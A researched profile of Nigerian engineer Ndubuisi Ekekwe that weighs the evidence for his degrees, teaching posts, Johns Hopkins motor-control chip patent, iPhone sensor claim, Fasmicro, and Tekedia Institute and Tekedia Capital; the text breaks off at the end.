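# Ndubuisi Ekekwe: Engineering Career, Companies and Writing

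## Who is Ndubuisi Ekekwe, and how was he trained?

Ndubuisi Ekekwe (born July 1975) is a Nigerian electrical engineer, entrepreneur and writer. He earned a doctorate at Johns Hopkins University, where he co-invented a chip to control the motors of surgical robots, and then worked on motion sensors at Analog Devices, an American semiconductor company. He founded Fasmicro (First Atlantic Semiconductors & Microelectronics), a Nigerian electronics company, and the African Institution of Technology, a US-based non-profit. More recently he has taught business at Tekedia Institute, a school he founded, and invested in African start-ups through Tekedia Capital. He also writes and speaks often about technology and economic development in Africa.

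His technical field is microelectronics, the design and manufacture of very small electronic circuits, mostly on silicon. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a complete circuit made on one piece of semiconductor, a material whose conductivity engineers can control. The manufacturer forms the transistors (tiny switches and amplifiers) and their wiring together, instead of soldering separate parts onto a board.

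### Owerri and Lagos

Ekekwe comes from Ovim, in the Isuikwuato area of Abia State in south-eastern Nigeria, and attended the Secondary Technical School there. In *Meet Ndubuisi Ekekwe, Nigerian scholar with invention contributions for iPhone in US*, a profile for the newspaper Vanguard, Busari (2024) credited him with a school record of eight distinctions but did not name the examination or the year.

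He studied engineering at the Federal University of Technology, Owerri, and graduated in August 1998. The month comes from *Ndubuisi Ekekwe*, an undated author's note on the website of the Information Resources Management Association (IRMA), which lists his degree as a BEng in electrical and electronics engineering. A 2009 blog profile, also titled *Ndubuisi Ekekwe*, gives the same year but places him in a department of electrical and computer engineering, with electronics and computer engineering as his specialism. The two sources are probably using different names for the same course. He graduated first in his class according to IRMA, and first in his department according to the blog. Later biographies repeat the claim without citing a list of results or any other university document.

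After Owerri he founded Ultinet Systems, a telephony and information technology firm, and later joined Diamond Bank in Lagos, where his last title was Banking Executive. IRMA gives this sequence without dates and does not indicate how senior the title was. The 2009 blog profile adds a spell at NNPC, the Nigerian state oil company, also without a role or year. The biographies do not mention Ultinet's customers, its size or what became of it.

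By May 2006 Ekekwe was publishing research with engineers at Johns Hopkins. He therefore probably worked at Ultinet and Diamond Bank and earned a master's degree in Alabama in the eight years after August 1998. He may have earned two Nigerian master's degrees in that period too. With so much in those years, some of the study presumably overlapped with the jobs.

### Four master's degrees and two doctorates

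Nearly every biography of Ekekwe contains the statement that he holds two doctoral and four master's degrees. Few of them itemise the six. The fullest list of the master's degrees is in the 2009 blog profile, *Ndubuisi Ekekwe*:

- an MBA from the University of Calabar, in south-eastern Nigeria
- an MTech (Master of Technology) from the Federal University of Technology, Akure, in the south-west
- an MS from Tuskegee University in Alabama
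- an MSE (Master of Science in Engineering) from Johns Hopkins

The list has no dates, and no subjects for the Akure and Tuskegee degrees. The Calabar MBA is slightly better supported, because it also appears in IRMA's note and in IGI Global's *Ndubuisi Ekekwe*, a later author's note on the site of the academic publisher that issued his edited books. However, authors usually supply such notes themselves, so the three texts may well come from one person. The evidence for the Akure and Tuskegee degrees is weaker, consisting of a blog profile and later summaries with the same content, though both degrees are plausible steps between an Owerri bachelor's degree and an American doctorate.

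One of Ekekwe's two doctorates is in management, from St. Clements University, according to the 2009 blog profile and Busari. According to IRMA and IGI Global, whose notes do not include the university's name, Ekekwe specialised in technology management and competitiveness during the MBA and the management doctorate. The biographies do not include the doctorate's date or thesis title, or any information about the university's accreditation.

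The biographies credit Ekekwe with "two doctoral and four master's degrees", "including a PhD" from Johns Hopkins, but don't name the other doctorate, so a reader may well assume it is also in engineering. Busari confusingly lists "two Doctorates in Management from St. Clements University and Electrical & Computer Engineering", evidently meaning one in management from St. Clements and one in engineering from Johns Hopkins. Only the Johns Hopkins doctorate is relevant to Ekekwe's standing as a chip designer.

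### Johns Hopkins

The biographies agree that Ekekwe's Hopkins PhD is in electrical and computer engineering, and Busari specifies microelectronics and medical robotics. The earliest record of his education that does not depend on a biography is a 2006 conference paper, *A configurable VLSI chip for DC motor control*. Ekekwe, Etienne-Cummings and Kazanzides (2006) presented a motor-control chip for small, low-current robots at the International Symposium on Circuits and Systems, held on the Greek island of Kos from 21 to 24 May. VLSI stands for very-large-scale integration, which means putting a great many transistors on a single chip. The IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, published the paper.

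Ralph Etienne-Cummings, the second author, ran the Computational Sensory-Motor Systems Lab at Johns Hopkins. A short blog post, *Visit to the JHU Computational Sensory-Motor Systems Lab* (2007), summarizes the lab's work at the time. Much of it was neuromorphic engineering, the building of sensors and circuits modeled on biological nervous systems. The group was also studying the nerve circuits of the spine to decode how they link sensation to movement and to use what it learned to control robots. It also worked on motion control and chips for surgery, which is the work the 2006 paper fits into. The post does not mention Ekekwe, but a reader's comment under the 2009 blog profile connects him to the group by linking to a personal page for him at a Hopkins web address that begins with "etienne".

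This evidence makes Etienne-Cummings the most likely supervisor of the doctorate, but it is not proof. Co-authors are not always supervisors, and Peter Kazanzides, the third author, may have co-supervised it. The biographies do not give the dissertation title, supervisor or year of award.

The evidence best fits a doctorate finished in or around 2009. The blog posted its profile of Ekekwe in August 2009, but the profile was probably written early that year, since it mentions an African Union congress in Kenya "this March" and a job he was about to start at an American semiconductor firm. It lists his Hopkins master's degree but not the PhD. The reader who left the comment treated this as an oversight and asked for the PhD to be added. If that reader was right, he could have finished somewhat earlier. IRMA's note includes the PhD, but it also describes him as a TED Fellow, so it cannot be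 earlier than December 2009. According to True Africa, an online magazine, he founded the African Institution of Technology while he was a doctoral student. That is compatible with the blog profile, which already lists him as the institution's founder and president.

IRMA and IGI Global both credit Ekekwe with four years on the "United States National Science Foundation ERC/CISST E&D committee", an item that belongs to his Hopkins years. Busari's profile at one point shortens this to the "United States National Science Foundation Committee", which is misleading. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the federal agency that funds much of America's basic research, and a seat on one of its own committees would suggest a part in national science policy or the award of grants. ERC/CISST was the Engineering Research Center for Computer-Integrated Surgical Systems and Technology, a university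 research centre based at Johns Hopkins and sponsored by the NSF. According to NeuroTech Harbor's staff biography *Ralph Eitenne-Cummings*, whose title misspells his name, Etienne-Cummings was the centre's associate director for education and outreach, so the "E" in "E&D" probably stands for education. If so, Ekekwe sat on a committee of the research centre where he was a student, in the area his senior co-author directed. That was a creditable role for a doctoral student, but a much more modest one than a seat on an NSF committee.

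### Teaching posts, and the Carnegie Mellon degree

Profiles from the past decade or so usually call him "Professor" or "Prof.", a title that in Nigeria, as in Britain, normally denotes the highest academic rank. In the earliest description, the 2009 blog profile, he had visiting appointments at two unnamed African universities. According to IRMA's note, he lectured at three universities as an adjunct, meaning a teacher outside the permanent staff. According to IGI Global's note, he was "Adjunct Professor of Engineering" at Babcock University, a private university in south-western Nigeria. The IGI Global note calls him "Dr. Ekekwe" near the beginning and "Prof Ekekwe" near the end, which suggests that the title came from the adjunct post.

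Later writers dropped the word "adjunct". Busari wrote that he held "professorships" at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and at Babcock. The Org's *Ndubuisi Ekekwe*, an unsourced entry on a website of company organisation charts, calls him a professor at both and credits him with helping to establish Carnegie Mellon's campus in Rwanda. Some biographies also list Covenant University, another Nigerian university, among his workplaces without giving a rank. All these statements are undated and come from biographies, not from the universities. Only the adjunct rank at Babcock is supported by any detail. He probably did some teaching at Carnegie Mellon, since it is mentioned so often, but his rank and how long he taught there are unknown.

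The Nigerians in Diaspora Commission, the federal agency for Nigerians abroad, gives a different account of Ekekwe's connection to Carnegie Mellon. Its *Professor Ndubuisi Ekekwe* lists three degrees: the Owerri bachelor's, the Hopkins PhD and a master's in electrical and computer engineering from Carnegie Mellon. It doesn't mention Calabar, Akure or Tuskegee, or a teaching post at Carnegie Mellon.

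The better evidence is against the commission's account of Carnegie Mellon, although a government agency is normally a stronger source than a blog. The 2009 list accounts for all four of Ekekwe's master's degrees, and none is from Carnegie Mellon. A later master's there would have made five, but True Africa gave the total as four, as did Busari in 2024. Busari and The Org also say he taught at Carnegie Mellon. The commission's page is imprecise in at least one other place, where it calls him a "Former Executive in the U.S. Semiconductor Industry". The Org describes his work at Analog Devices as engineering, and the only executive title in his earlier biographies is from Diamond Bank.

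Most likely, whoever compiled the page listed a teaching post as a degree or attached the wrong university to the Hopkins master's. Carnegie Mellon's registrar could quickly confirm whether he earned a master's there. Until that is confirmed, the degree is best left off any list of his qualifications.

### Honours

On 14 December 2009, the American conference organisation TED named Ekekwe one of 25 new TED Fellows, who would attend its conference in Long Beach, California, the following February. The World Economic Forum named him a Young Global Leader in 2013. According to True Africa, he was also an IBM Global Entrepreneur and sat on the selection board of the Tony Elumelu Entrepreneurship Program, a $100 million scheme for African founders. In 2020, the Nigerian newspaper The Guardian included him in a list of 60 notable Nigerians to mark 60 years of independence.

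### How the profiles copy one another

Much of the agreement among the many published profiles of Ekekwe comes from copying and is not independent confirmation. The clearest case is Busari's article in Vanguard, one of Nigeria's large national newspapers, which introduces its account of Ekekwe's robotics patent with the words "According to Wikipedia". The Wikipedia article on Ekekwe has nine references. Three are pages on Tekedia, Ekekwe's own publishing site, including his "About the Author" page. Two others are profiles on different websites with the same phrase in their headlines, "A Nigerian Genius Making Remarkable Tech Strides". For several of the claims, the citations therefore lead from the newspaper back to Ekekwe himself.

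Other borrowings show up in the wording. Busari's phrase "a robotic system which the United States Government acquired assignee rights", which is missing a preposition, also appears in SPE Symposium's *Prof. Ndubuisi Ekekwe*, a speaker's biography for a 2024 energy conference. The two texts then match almost word for word on the degrees, the iPhone sensor and the professorships. Busari also tells the story of the iPhone sensor three times in slightly different words, as though someone had joined several existing biographies without removing the overlap.

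IGI Global's note, from 2010 or later, describes Ekekwe as "a player in the U.S. semiconductor industry" who develops "innovative microchips". Busari's 2024 profile uses nearly the same wording, also in the present tense. Two other sources indicate that his American chip career was over by then. The diaspora commission treats it as finished, and The Org lists him as Lead Faculty at Tekedia Institute from September 2016.

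The claims may still be true. People routinely write their own author's notes, and conference organisers and reporters copy them. But ten profiles with the same sentence about six degrees amount to one piece of testimony, most likely Ekekwe's own. The 2006 conference paper is separate evidence because it comes from the publication record of his field and lists two Hopkins engineers as his co-authors. TED's announcement of its fellows is also first-hand, but only for the fellowship. The biographies are the only evidence for his degrees from Calabar, Akure, Tuskegee and St. Clements, and for all of his teaching posts.

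## What did he design at Johns Hopkins and Analog Devices?

Ekekwe's best-documented engineering work is a chip for controlling small electric motors, which he designed with two Johns Hopkins colleagues around the time of his doctorate. *Adaptive and Reconfigurable System for DC Motor Control* (Kazanzides, Ekekwe and Etienne-Cummings, 2008), a US patent application filed on 3 April 2008, describes the chip and the surgical problem that prompted it. His later work at Analog Devices is much harder to document, though it is the basis of his most repeated claim, that he helped design a motion sensor for the iPhone.

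### A robot with 34 motors

Surgeons can operate on the throat through a laryngoscope, a narrow tube inserted through the patient's mouth. They pass a viewing instrument and several long tools down the tube, but the tools are too awkward for jobs such as stitching a vocal fold. In 2004 the engineers Simaan and Taylor and the surgeon Flint described a robot for this work, with three arms on a rotating base. Each arm had 11 axes, or independent directions of movement, with seven in the snake-like unit at its end and four in the unit that moved it. With one more for the base, the robot had 34 axes and needed 34 motors.

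The motors were small and drew little current. Commercial amplifiers were built for several amps, so their current readings were too coarse. Kapoor, Simaan and Kazanzides therefore designed their own circuit board, the Low Power Motor Controller, and published it in 2004. Each board plugged into a PC and drove four axes, so the robot needed nine boards in several PCs. Each board had a 68-conductor signal cable and a 9-conductor power cable, for a total of 693 conductors across the nine boards.

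The boards were too big to sit beside the robot without blocking the surgeon's view, and the drag of nine sets of cables could make the robot less accurate. The boards were also inconvenient to reuse, because each new type of motor needed several resistors chosen to suit its winding resistance.

A single chip could be much smaller, and software could adjust it to different motors. Ekekwe and colleagues had already presented such a chip in their 2006 conference paper. US law gave inventors one year after publication to apply for a patent. The three filed a provisional patent application, a preliminary filing that secures an early filing date, on 6 April 2007, about six weeks before the first anniversary of the conference.

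The chip drew heavily on the 2004 board, which Ekekwe did not co-author. Kazanzides and colleagues credited the board as the basis for their circuit for measuring speed and position. That circuit originally ran on an FPGA, a chip whose logic can be reconfigured after manufacture, and the new design moved it into custom silicon and added the analog parts. Ekekwe was the first author of the 2006 paper, and in engineering the first author has usually done most of the work, so he probably did most of the chip design. The patent lists three inventors without specifying what each contributed.

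### What the chip measures and controls

The chip takes in three signals:

- **Movement.** An encoder on the motor produces electrical pulses as the shaft turns.
- **Starting position.** A potentiometer, or variable resistor, gives the shaft's initial angle. The encoder cannot supply this because it registers only changes.
- **Current.** A small resistor in series with the motor produces a voltage proportional to the current through it.

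The chip converts these signals into numbers and sends them over a serial link to a separate microprocessor. The microprocessor sends back a voltage command, a maximum current and a gain setting for an amplifier on the chip. A power amplifier outside the chip then drives the motor. The chip runs on about 5 volts, but a power amplifier with a gain of 10 lets it control 48-volt motors.

To control speed, the processor keeps the current limit fixed and varies the voltage command in response to the measured speed. To control torque (turning force), it keeps the voltage command fixed and varies the current limit, because torque depends on the motor's current. To control position, it starts from the potentiometer reading, follows the encoder count and varies the voltage until the shaft reaches its target.

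Some biographies credit Ekekwe with a "microcontroller" for medical robots. That word normally means a small computer on one chip, but in this system the computer is the separate microprocessor.

In the main design, one chip controls one motor. Kazanzides and colleagues also proposed versions with several controllers on a chip; without them, the 34-motor robot would have needed 34 chips. Their two performance graphs show simulated errors and predicted counts, so they don't show how the chip performed in a robot or in surgery.

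### Keeping the speed constant under load

When a surgical tool presses against tissue, its motor draws more current and slows down unless the circuit corrects for it. A turning motor generates a voltage, called the back EMF (Ve), that opposes the supply and is proportional to the motor's speed. The circuit must therefore keep Ve constant to keep the speed constant.

The voltage from the power amplifier, Vout, divides into three parts:

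Vout = Im·Rm + Ve + Im·Rs

Im is the motor current, Rm is the resistance of the motor's winding, and Rs is the resistance of the small current-sensing resistor. If Vout is fixed and Im rises, the voltage drop across the two resistances increases and Ve falls. Raising Vout by exactly the voltage drop across the resistances corrects this.

The amplifier on the chip multiplies the sensed voltage, Im·Rs, by a gain G2 and passes the result to the power amplifier. Two resistors, R1 and R2, set the power amplifier's own gain. The currents at its input must balance:

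(Vout − G2·Im·Rs)/R2 + (Vcontrol − G2·Im·Rs)/R1 = 0

Vcontrol is the processor's voltage command. Solving for Vout gives:

Vout = G2·Im·Rs·(1 + R2/R1) − (R2/R1)·Vcontrol

With Vcontrol fixed, each extra amp raises Vout by G2·Rs·(1 + R2/R1) volts. The two resistances take up Rm + Rs volts for each extra amp. Setting these amounts equal gives the required gain:

G2 = (Rm/Rs + 1)/(R2/R1 + 1)

The application introduces this derivation with the condition that Vout is constant. That must be a slip, since the method works by changing Vout while Vcontrol stays constant.

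For example, let Rm = 10 ohms, Rs = 1 ohm and R2/R1 = 10. The gain is then (10 + 1)/(10 + 1) = 1. If the current rises by 0.1 A, the voltage across the two resistances rises by 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 V. The sensing resistor accounts for 0.1 V of this. The chip's amplifier passes that 0.1 V to the power amplifier unchanged, and the power amplifier multiplies it by 11. This supplies the extra 1.1 V, so the motor keeps its speed. A motor with a 21-ohm winding would need a gain of 2, which the processor could set without anyone changing a resistor.

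The formula depends on an accurate value for Rm, which can change in use, for example as the winding warms up. If the gain is too low, the motor slows under load. If it is too high, the motor speeds up. The inventors therefore had the processor adjust the gain from the measured speed. Their rule appears in the granted patent, US 7,835,630, *Adaptive and reconfigurable system for DC motor control*:

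k(m+1) = k(m) − μ[ω(m+1) − ω(m)]

Here ω is the motor's speed, m is the time step number and μ sets the size of each correction. If the speed drops between two steps, the bracket is negative and k goes up. The rule makes sense only if k is the total feedback gain, G2·(R2/R1 + 1), which would start at 11 in the illustration above. The application does use k for this gain, although the patent defines k as the back-EMF constant, which relates a motor's speed to its back EMF.

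Used alone, the rule would reduce a loss of speed but not quite remove it, because over many steps the total change in k is proportional to the total change in speed since the start. The processor would have to correct the remainder through Vcontrol.

### Two ways to measure speed

All of this depends on a good speed measurement. The encoder is a disc with evenly spaced slots. Light shines through the slots onto two sensors, which produce two trains of pulses a quarter of a cycle apart. The order of the pulses gives the direction of rotation, and their number gives how far the disc has turned.

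The chip measures speed in two ways at once. In frequency counting, it counts the encoder pulses that arrive in a fixed window of time. In period counting, it counts the ticks of a fast clock between one encoder pulse and the next. With m now standing for the number of slots, the formulas for speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) are:

Frequency counting: speed = 60·Nf/(m·Tf)

Period counting: speed = 60·fp/(m·Np)

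Nf and Np are the two counts, Tf is the window's length in seconds, and fp is the clock rate in ticks per second.

The following figures are an illustration, for an encoder with 500 slots, a 1 MHz clock and a 10-millisecond window:

| Motor speed | Encoder pulses in the window | Clock ticks between pulses |
|---|---|---|
| 60 rpm | 5 | 2,000 |
| 1,200 rpm | 100 | 100 |
| 12,000 rpm | 1,000 | 10 |

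Either count can be off by one because the pulses do not line up exactly with the window or the clock. This makes frequency counting inaccurate at low speeds and period counting inaccurate at high speeds. At 60 rpm, an error of one pulse in five changes the frequency reading by 20%, while an error of one tick in 2,000 changes the period reading by 0.05%. At 12,000 rpm, the error is 0.1% for frequency counting and 10% for period counting.

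Period counting also has a minimum speed, because the chip's 16-bit counters stop at 65,535. In this example, the minimum is about 1.8 rpm.

The two counts are equal at a threshold speed, which follows from setting Nf equal to Np:

threshold = (60/m)·√(fp/Tf)

For the figures above, this gives 1,200 rpm. The online text of the application is missing the root sign, so its formula would give 12 million rpm.

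The processor receives both readings and picks the better one. Kazanzides and colleagues left this selection off the chip because the circuit for it would have taken up too much silicon. The processor can also change the clock rate and window length to suit another motor or encoder.

### Did the US government acquire the patent?

According to Busari's profile and the 2024 conference biography, Ekekwe created a robotic system to which the US government "acquired assignee rights". An assignee is someone to whom an inventor has transferred ownership, so the phrase suggests that the government acquired the patent.

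The patent covers motor-control circuits, not a whole robot. It is narrower than the application, which included a claim to any motor-control chip with the speed-and-position circuit. The main claims in the granted patent all add details, such as a particular counting circuit or the adaptive rule.

The available patent records do not show who owns the patent for *Adaptive and Reconfigurable System for DC Motor Control*. The legal website Justia's copy of the application gives the inventors and the patent number but no assignee. The patent-data site RPX Insight lists two assignments without naming the parties. Johns Hopkins is the most likely owner, since American universities normally take ownership of inventions from their laboratories.

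The second recorded assignment may well be a licence to the government. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university can keep the patent on an invention made with federal money, but the government receives a licence to use it. In its standard grant terms, NSF (1992) described that licence as "nonexclusive, nontransferable, irrevocable" and paid-up. The government can use the invention, or have a contractor use it on its behalf, without paying royalties. Unlike an owner, it cannot sell the patent or stop others from using the invention.

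The university confirms the licence in a short document. The form in NSF's *Appendix A to Part 650* is headed "License to the United States Government", and NIST, the federal standards institute, uses very similar wording in its *Bayh-Dole and iEdison Confirmatory License (CL) Checklist*. The US patent office records these licences in the same register as transfers of ownership, with the government agency in the "assignee" field, so someone who looked up the patent could easily have thought that the government had acquired it.

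A recent lawsuit shows the difference in practice. The University of South Florida sued the government over mice covered by the university's patent. A laboratory had been producing the mice for the government. The government did not own the patent, but it argued that Bayh-Dole gave it a licence. The trial court agreed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit (2024) heard the appeal.

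Federal money may have paid for Ekekwe's chip, because the NSF sponsored the surgical-robotics centre at Johns Hopkins. But federal rules require a university to acknowledge government support in the patent text, and the 2008 application has no such statement, though the inventors could have added one before the patent was granted.

The government could also own the patents outright. The NSF terms allow the agency to request ownership if a university fails to report an invention on time, declines to keep it or abandons the patent. But that would mean the university had missed a deadline or given up its rights, which is not the distinction the biographies imply. A routine licence is the most likely explanation, and the two entries in the patent office's assignment register would confirm it or rule it out.

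### Analog Devices and the iPhone claim

Ekekwe probably joined Analog Devices in 2009, since the blog profile from that year describes him as about to start at an American semiconductor firm. The biographies do not include a leaving date. They credit him with helping to design an iPhone accelerometer. They also credit him with a type of packaging that was new to the company's inertial (motion) sensors, the wafer-level chip-scale package.

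An accelerometer measures acceleration, including the pull of gravity, which lets a phone detect which way up it is. A typical one contains a tiny silicon weight on springs. When the device moves or tilts, the weight shifts slightly, and a circuit converts the shift into an electrical signal. Analog Devices had long experience with such sensors. Its *Dual Axis, Low g, Fully Integrated Accelerometers* describes an earlier model with the sensor and its electronics on a single chip.

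The published teardowns, in which engineers take a phone apart and identify its components, do not support the iPhone claim:

- **iPhone 3G (2008):** Electronic Design's *Component Suppliers for the iPhone 3G Based on Physical Teardown* lists an accelerometer from STMicroelectronics, a European competitor of Analog Devices. This phone also came out before Ekekwe is likely to have joined the company.
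- **iPhone 4 (2010):** TechInsights (2010) identified the accelerometer as an STMicroelectronics LIS331DH. iFixit's *iPhone 4 Verizon Teardown* also found an STMicroelectronics part in the version for the Verizon network.
- **iPhone 5s (2013):** TechInsights' *Apple iPhone 5s Teardown* identified a Bosch accelerometer. The firm had expected STMicroelectronics again, and had never before seen a Bosch part in an Apple product.

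These teardowns do not cover every model, and Apple could have used a second supplier in some phones. But the claim does not include a part number or an iPhone model, so there is nothing specific to compare with the teardowns.

Analog Devices' own publications do not support the claim either. *The Five Motion Senses* credits the iPhone and Nintendo's Wii with making motion sensors widely known, but this does not show that the company supplied Apple. When Analog Devices promoted Sam Zhang to fellow, it described him as the principal designer of its low-g accelerometers for more than a decade. These sensors measure small accelerations and are the kind that phones use. Zhang joined in 2001, so that decade probably overlapped with Ekekwe's time there. Ekekwe could still have worked on one of these products as part of a team.

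On present evidence, the claim that he helped design a sensor that Apple used is probably wrong. He may have worked on an accelerometer intended for phones, or one that Analog Devices hoped to sell to Apple, and later biographies could have turned that into a sensor "for the iPhone". His known publications from Johns Hopkins, the 2006 paper and the patent, are about motor control, so they are not evidence either way.

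The packaging claim is more plausible. Manufacturers make many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Normally they saw the wafer into separate chips and then put each one in a protective package. With a wafer-level chip-scale package, they do most or all of the packaging before sawing, according to the patent *Wafer scale chip scale packaging of vertically integrated MEMS sensors with electronics*. The finished part is hardly bigger than the chip, which suits phones and other portable devices.

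Semiconductor Digest's *mCube unveils the world’s smallest 1x1mm accelerometer* describes an example from another company, a sensor that measures 1.1 by 1.1 millimetres and takes up about 70% less area than one measuring 2 by 2 millimetres. The technique is harder to apply to a motion sensor than to an ordinary chip, because the package must leave the moving parts free and put very little stress on them.

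Ekekwe's training would have suited him to develop such a package. Only the biographies support the claims that he led the work and that the package was the company's first. An Analog Devices patent or technical paper on the package naming him would be good evidence of his part in it.

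## What has he founded, and what does he run now?

Ekekwe now works mainly under the Tekedia name, as Lead Faculty of Tekedia Institute and chairman of Tekedia Capital. His two older organisations are Fasmicro, which the Nigerian diaspora commission (NiDCOM) includes in its current list of his ventures, and the African Institution of Technology, which is not on that list.

The African Institution of Technology is probably the oldest of the four, since it existed by 2009. IRMA's author note, *Ndubuisi Ekekwe*, dates from about 2010 and mentions the institution and his early telephony firm, Ultinet, but not Fasmicro, so Ekekwe probably founded Fasmicro a little later. The biographies do not give a year.

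### The African Institution of Technology

The institution, also known as AFRIT, is a US-based non-profit. According to Neptune Prime's *Meet founder of First Atlantic Semiconductors & Microelectronics, Ndubuisi Ekekwe*, it aims to support practical education, encourage governments to adopt technology policies and help technology grow from the bottom up in African economies. In its note, IRMA credits Ekekwe with more than 35 seminars and workshops on technology design, innovation and diffusion. IRMA does not connect them to AFRIT, but the subjects fit AFRIT's aims.

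Its best-documented project is a map of Nigeria's business clusters, groups of firms in similar industries. On 27 February 2014 the Tony Elumelu Foundation (2014), a Nigerian charity that supports entrepreneurs, announced a grant of an undisclosed amount to the institution's education foundation for the work. The researchers planned to cover all six of Nigeria's geopolitical zones and expected to find at least two clusters in each, or 12 in total. Ekekwe said the map would help explain why leather artisans had gathered in Aba, for example, and what might enable a network of solar power businesses in Sokoto. The foundation wanted the results for its own programmes and for government policy.

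The researchers collected their data through a survey on the project's website. That was cheap, but it would tend to miss small workshops without internet access, which were probably common in Aba's leather trade. It is unclear whether the project ever produced a finished map.

The institution's finances are just as obscure. American charities normally file a public tax return each year, but none has been found under the institution's name. This does not show that it broke any rules, because a charity with receipts of $50,000 or less can file a short electronic notice without accounts. The body that received the 2014 grant may also have had a separate registration, perhaps in Nigeria.

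The 2014 grant is also the institution's last dated activity on record. When Ekekwe's recent biographies mention it, they still call him its founder but describe no current programme. It is probably dormant or very small.

### Fasmicro

Fasmicro began as an embedded-systems company. An embedded system is a small computer built into a device to do one job, such as running a washing machine or a card reader. The processor that adjusted the motors in Ekekwe's Johns Hopkins design is another example.

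A manufacturer that wants a battery inverter for homes with unreliable mains power might hire an embedded-systems company. The company would choose a processor and sensors, design the circuit board, and write a program that measures the battery's voltage and switches the house between mains and battery. It would then test a prototype and send the design to a factory. The manufacturer would pay for the design, the finished boards, or both. Some embedded-systems companies also earn money by teaching other engineers to do this work.

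It is hard to establish how much of this Fasmicro has done. NiDCOM describes it as a company "focused on microelectronics, embedded systems, and innovation solutions", while The Org's *Ndubuisi Ekekwe* calls it a "diversified conglomerate". Neither lists any products, clients, turnover or staff numbers. Fasmicro also overlaps with Ekekwe's investment business, since founders seeking money from Tekedia Capital have had to apply through a Fasmicro email address.

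The SPE Symposium's 2024 speaker biography lists Ekekwe as chairman of Fasmicro. Neptune Prime, without giving dates, also describes him as co-chairman of JPL Financial Group, a Californian firm that raises capital for African projects, and co-founder of Atlantic Americas, an engineering firm in northern Nigeria.

#### The Intel authorisation

SPE Symposium also calls Fasmicro "Intel Corp's only Africa certified and authorized programmable microprocessor partner". This almost certainly refers to FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits. "Programmable microprocessor" is the wrong term, because a microprocessor's circuits are fixed and only its software changes. Intel entered the FPGA business in 2015 by buying the FPGA maker Altera.

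The claim has some support. Intel certified outside companies around the world to teach FPGA design, and the only one it listed for Africa was a partner serving Nigeria, probably Fasmicro. The certification was for training, so it is not evidence that Intel bought anything from Fasmicro or hired it to design chips.

The authorisation also seems to have ended. After Intel revived the Altera name for its FPGA business, Altera at first still advertised certified partners in Africa. By April 2026, Altera's *Field Programmable Gate Arrays (FPGA) Technical Training* listed partners in Asia, Europe, Israel, Brazil and Canada, but none in Africa. The biographies' claim was probably true of FPGA training a few years ago but is now out of date.

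#### "West Africa's leading embedded systems company"

Neptune Prime and several other profiles use this description without comparing Fasmicro with any other company. A fair ranking would need sales, staff numbers or products shipped, and Fasmicro has not published any of these.

Fasmicro had competitors. *Abuja's Jack of All Tools*, an article in the American DIY electronics magazine Make:, describes Microscale Embedded, which an engineer at Nigeria's satellite agency founded in 2007. Microscale first sold components to hobbyists building prototypes and later started its own production. The article also mentions Grit Systems, which works on managing and monitoring household power. Fasmicro may have been larger than either, but its description of itself as "leading" is best treated as advertising.

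### Tekedia Institute

Ekekwe's post at Tekedia Institute dates from 2016, but its main course, the Tekedia Mini-MBA, seems to be more recent. The fourth edition began in February 2021, and the institute already had graduates in 2020. If there were two or three editions a year, the first would have been in late 2019 or early 2020. The course was already running when ThisDay's *Tekedia Institute Unveils Mini-MBA Programme* (2022) reported its "launch".

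ThisDay placed the institute in Boston, but all the teaching is online. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether the institute is a company or a charity.

#### What the Mini-MBA teaches

The Mini-MBA is a 12-week management course for working professionals and business owners. Its theme in both 2021 and 2023 was "Innovation, Growth & Digital Execution", with the subtitle "Techniques for Building Category-King Companies". A category king is a company that dominates its type of product. In a notice for the February 2021 edition that Techpoint Africa carried, the institute advertised courses in more than 32 areas of business and leadership.

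Most of the teachers are working managers, not academics. The institute counted more than 100 of them in early 2021 and 140 by July, according to Techpoint Africa's *Founders & Investors, Tekedia Capital Syndicate Invested $3.5M in Q2 2021* (2021), another of Tekedia's own notices. They came from companies such as Microsoft, Shell, KPMG, Flutterwave and Nigerian Breweries. Students can get some idea of the teachers' experience from this list, but it does not mean that the companies endorsed the course. With so many teachers in 12 weeks, each could have had only a small part in it.

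#### One learner's route

The Tekedia Mini-MBA edition that ran from 8 February to 3 May 2021 cost 50,000 naira, or $140 for those paying in dollars, according to Nairametrics' promotional article *Register for Tekedia Mini-MBA* (2021). Learners could pay by bank transfer, PayPal, Flutterwave or Bitcoin. The institute reported that companies sponsored more than 30% of its learners, and it named Lily Hospitals and Soulmate Industries among the sponsors.

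She would then work through recorded lessons in her own time, so she could fit the course around her job. By July 2021 the institute was also holding live Zoom sessions three times a week, or about 36 over the 12-week course. She would graduate at the end, although it is unclear from the institute's notices what work, if any, she would have to pass.

Her certificate would be for a "mini-MBA", a common name for a short business course, and not for an MBA. No university or accrediting body is on record as giving credit for this course. The certificate's value would depend on what she learned and whether her employer respected it. The institute reported that its learners had found new jobs, won promotions and raised funding, but it published no survey or comparison with similar people who had not taken the course.

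#### Enrolment and price

Tekedia reported in July 2021 that the Mini-MBA had attracted people from 38 countries, but did not say how many people in total. Around then, Ekekwe spoke of "a couple of thousands of people" in what he called the Tekedia ecosystem, which may also have included readers of his website. At the full dollar price, 1,000 learners would have brought in $140,000.

The course was still running in 2023, when Leadership, a Nigerian newspaper, announced an edition from 5 June to 2 September. The 2021 fee is a poor guide to today's price because the naira lost roughly three-quarters of its value against the dollar between 2021 and 2025.

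### Tekedia Capital

Ekekwe launched Tekedia Capital in January 2021. In an undated Techpoint Africa interview, *How Tekedia Capital invests*, he traced the idea to an essay he had published the month before the launch. He had argued that every digital platform would eventually have to offer a financial service, and he wanted to follow his own advice. He already had an audience in the Tekedia ecosystem.

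The school and the investment business have been closely linked ever since. From July 2021, people who joined Tekedia Capital were automatically enrolled in the Mini-MBA. This gives new investors some business training, but Ekekwe is also teaching people who may pay him for access to investments, so he has a financial interest in making and keeping them enthusiastic about African start-ups.

#### A syndicate, not a fund

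The Guardian Nigeria called Tekedia Capital a "venture capital firm" in 2023, but Ekekwe told Techpoint Africa that it is an investment syndicate. In a venture capital fund, investors commit their money in advance and the managers choose the companies. In a syndicate, the organiser presents one company at a time and each member decides whether to invest.

Ekekwe preferred this model partly because it allows smaller investments. A large fund needs to sell its shares at a very large profit to give its investors a good return. He argued that a smaller shareholder has a better chance of selling to a bigger investor when the start-up next raises money.

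A member's money reaches a start-up as follows, on the terms in the Techpoint Africa interview:

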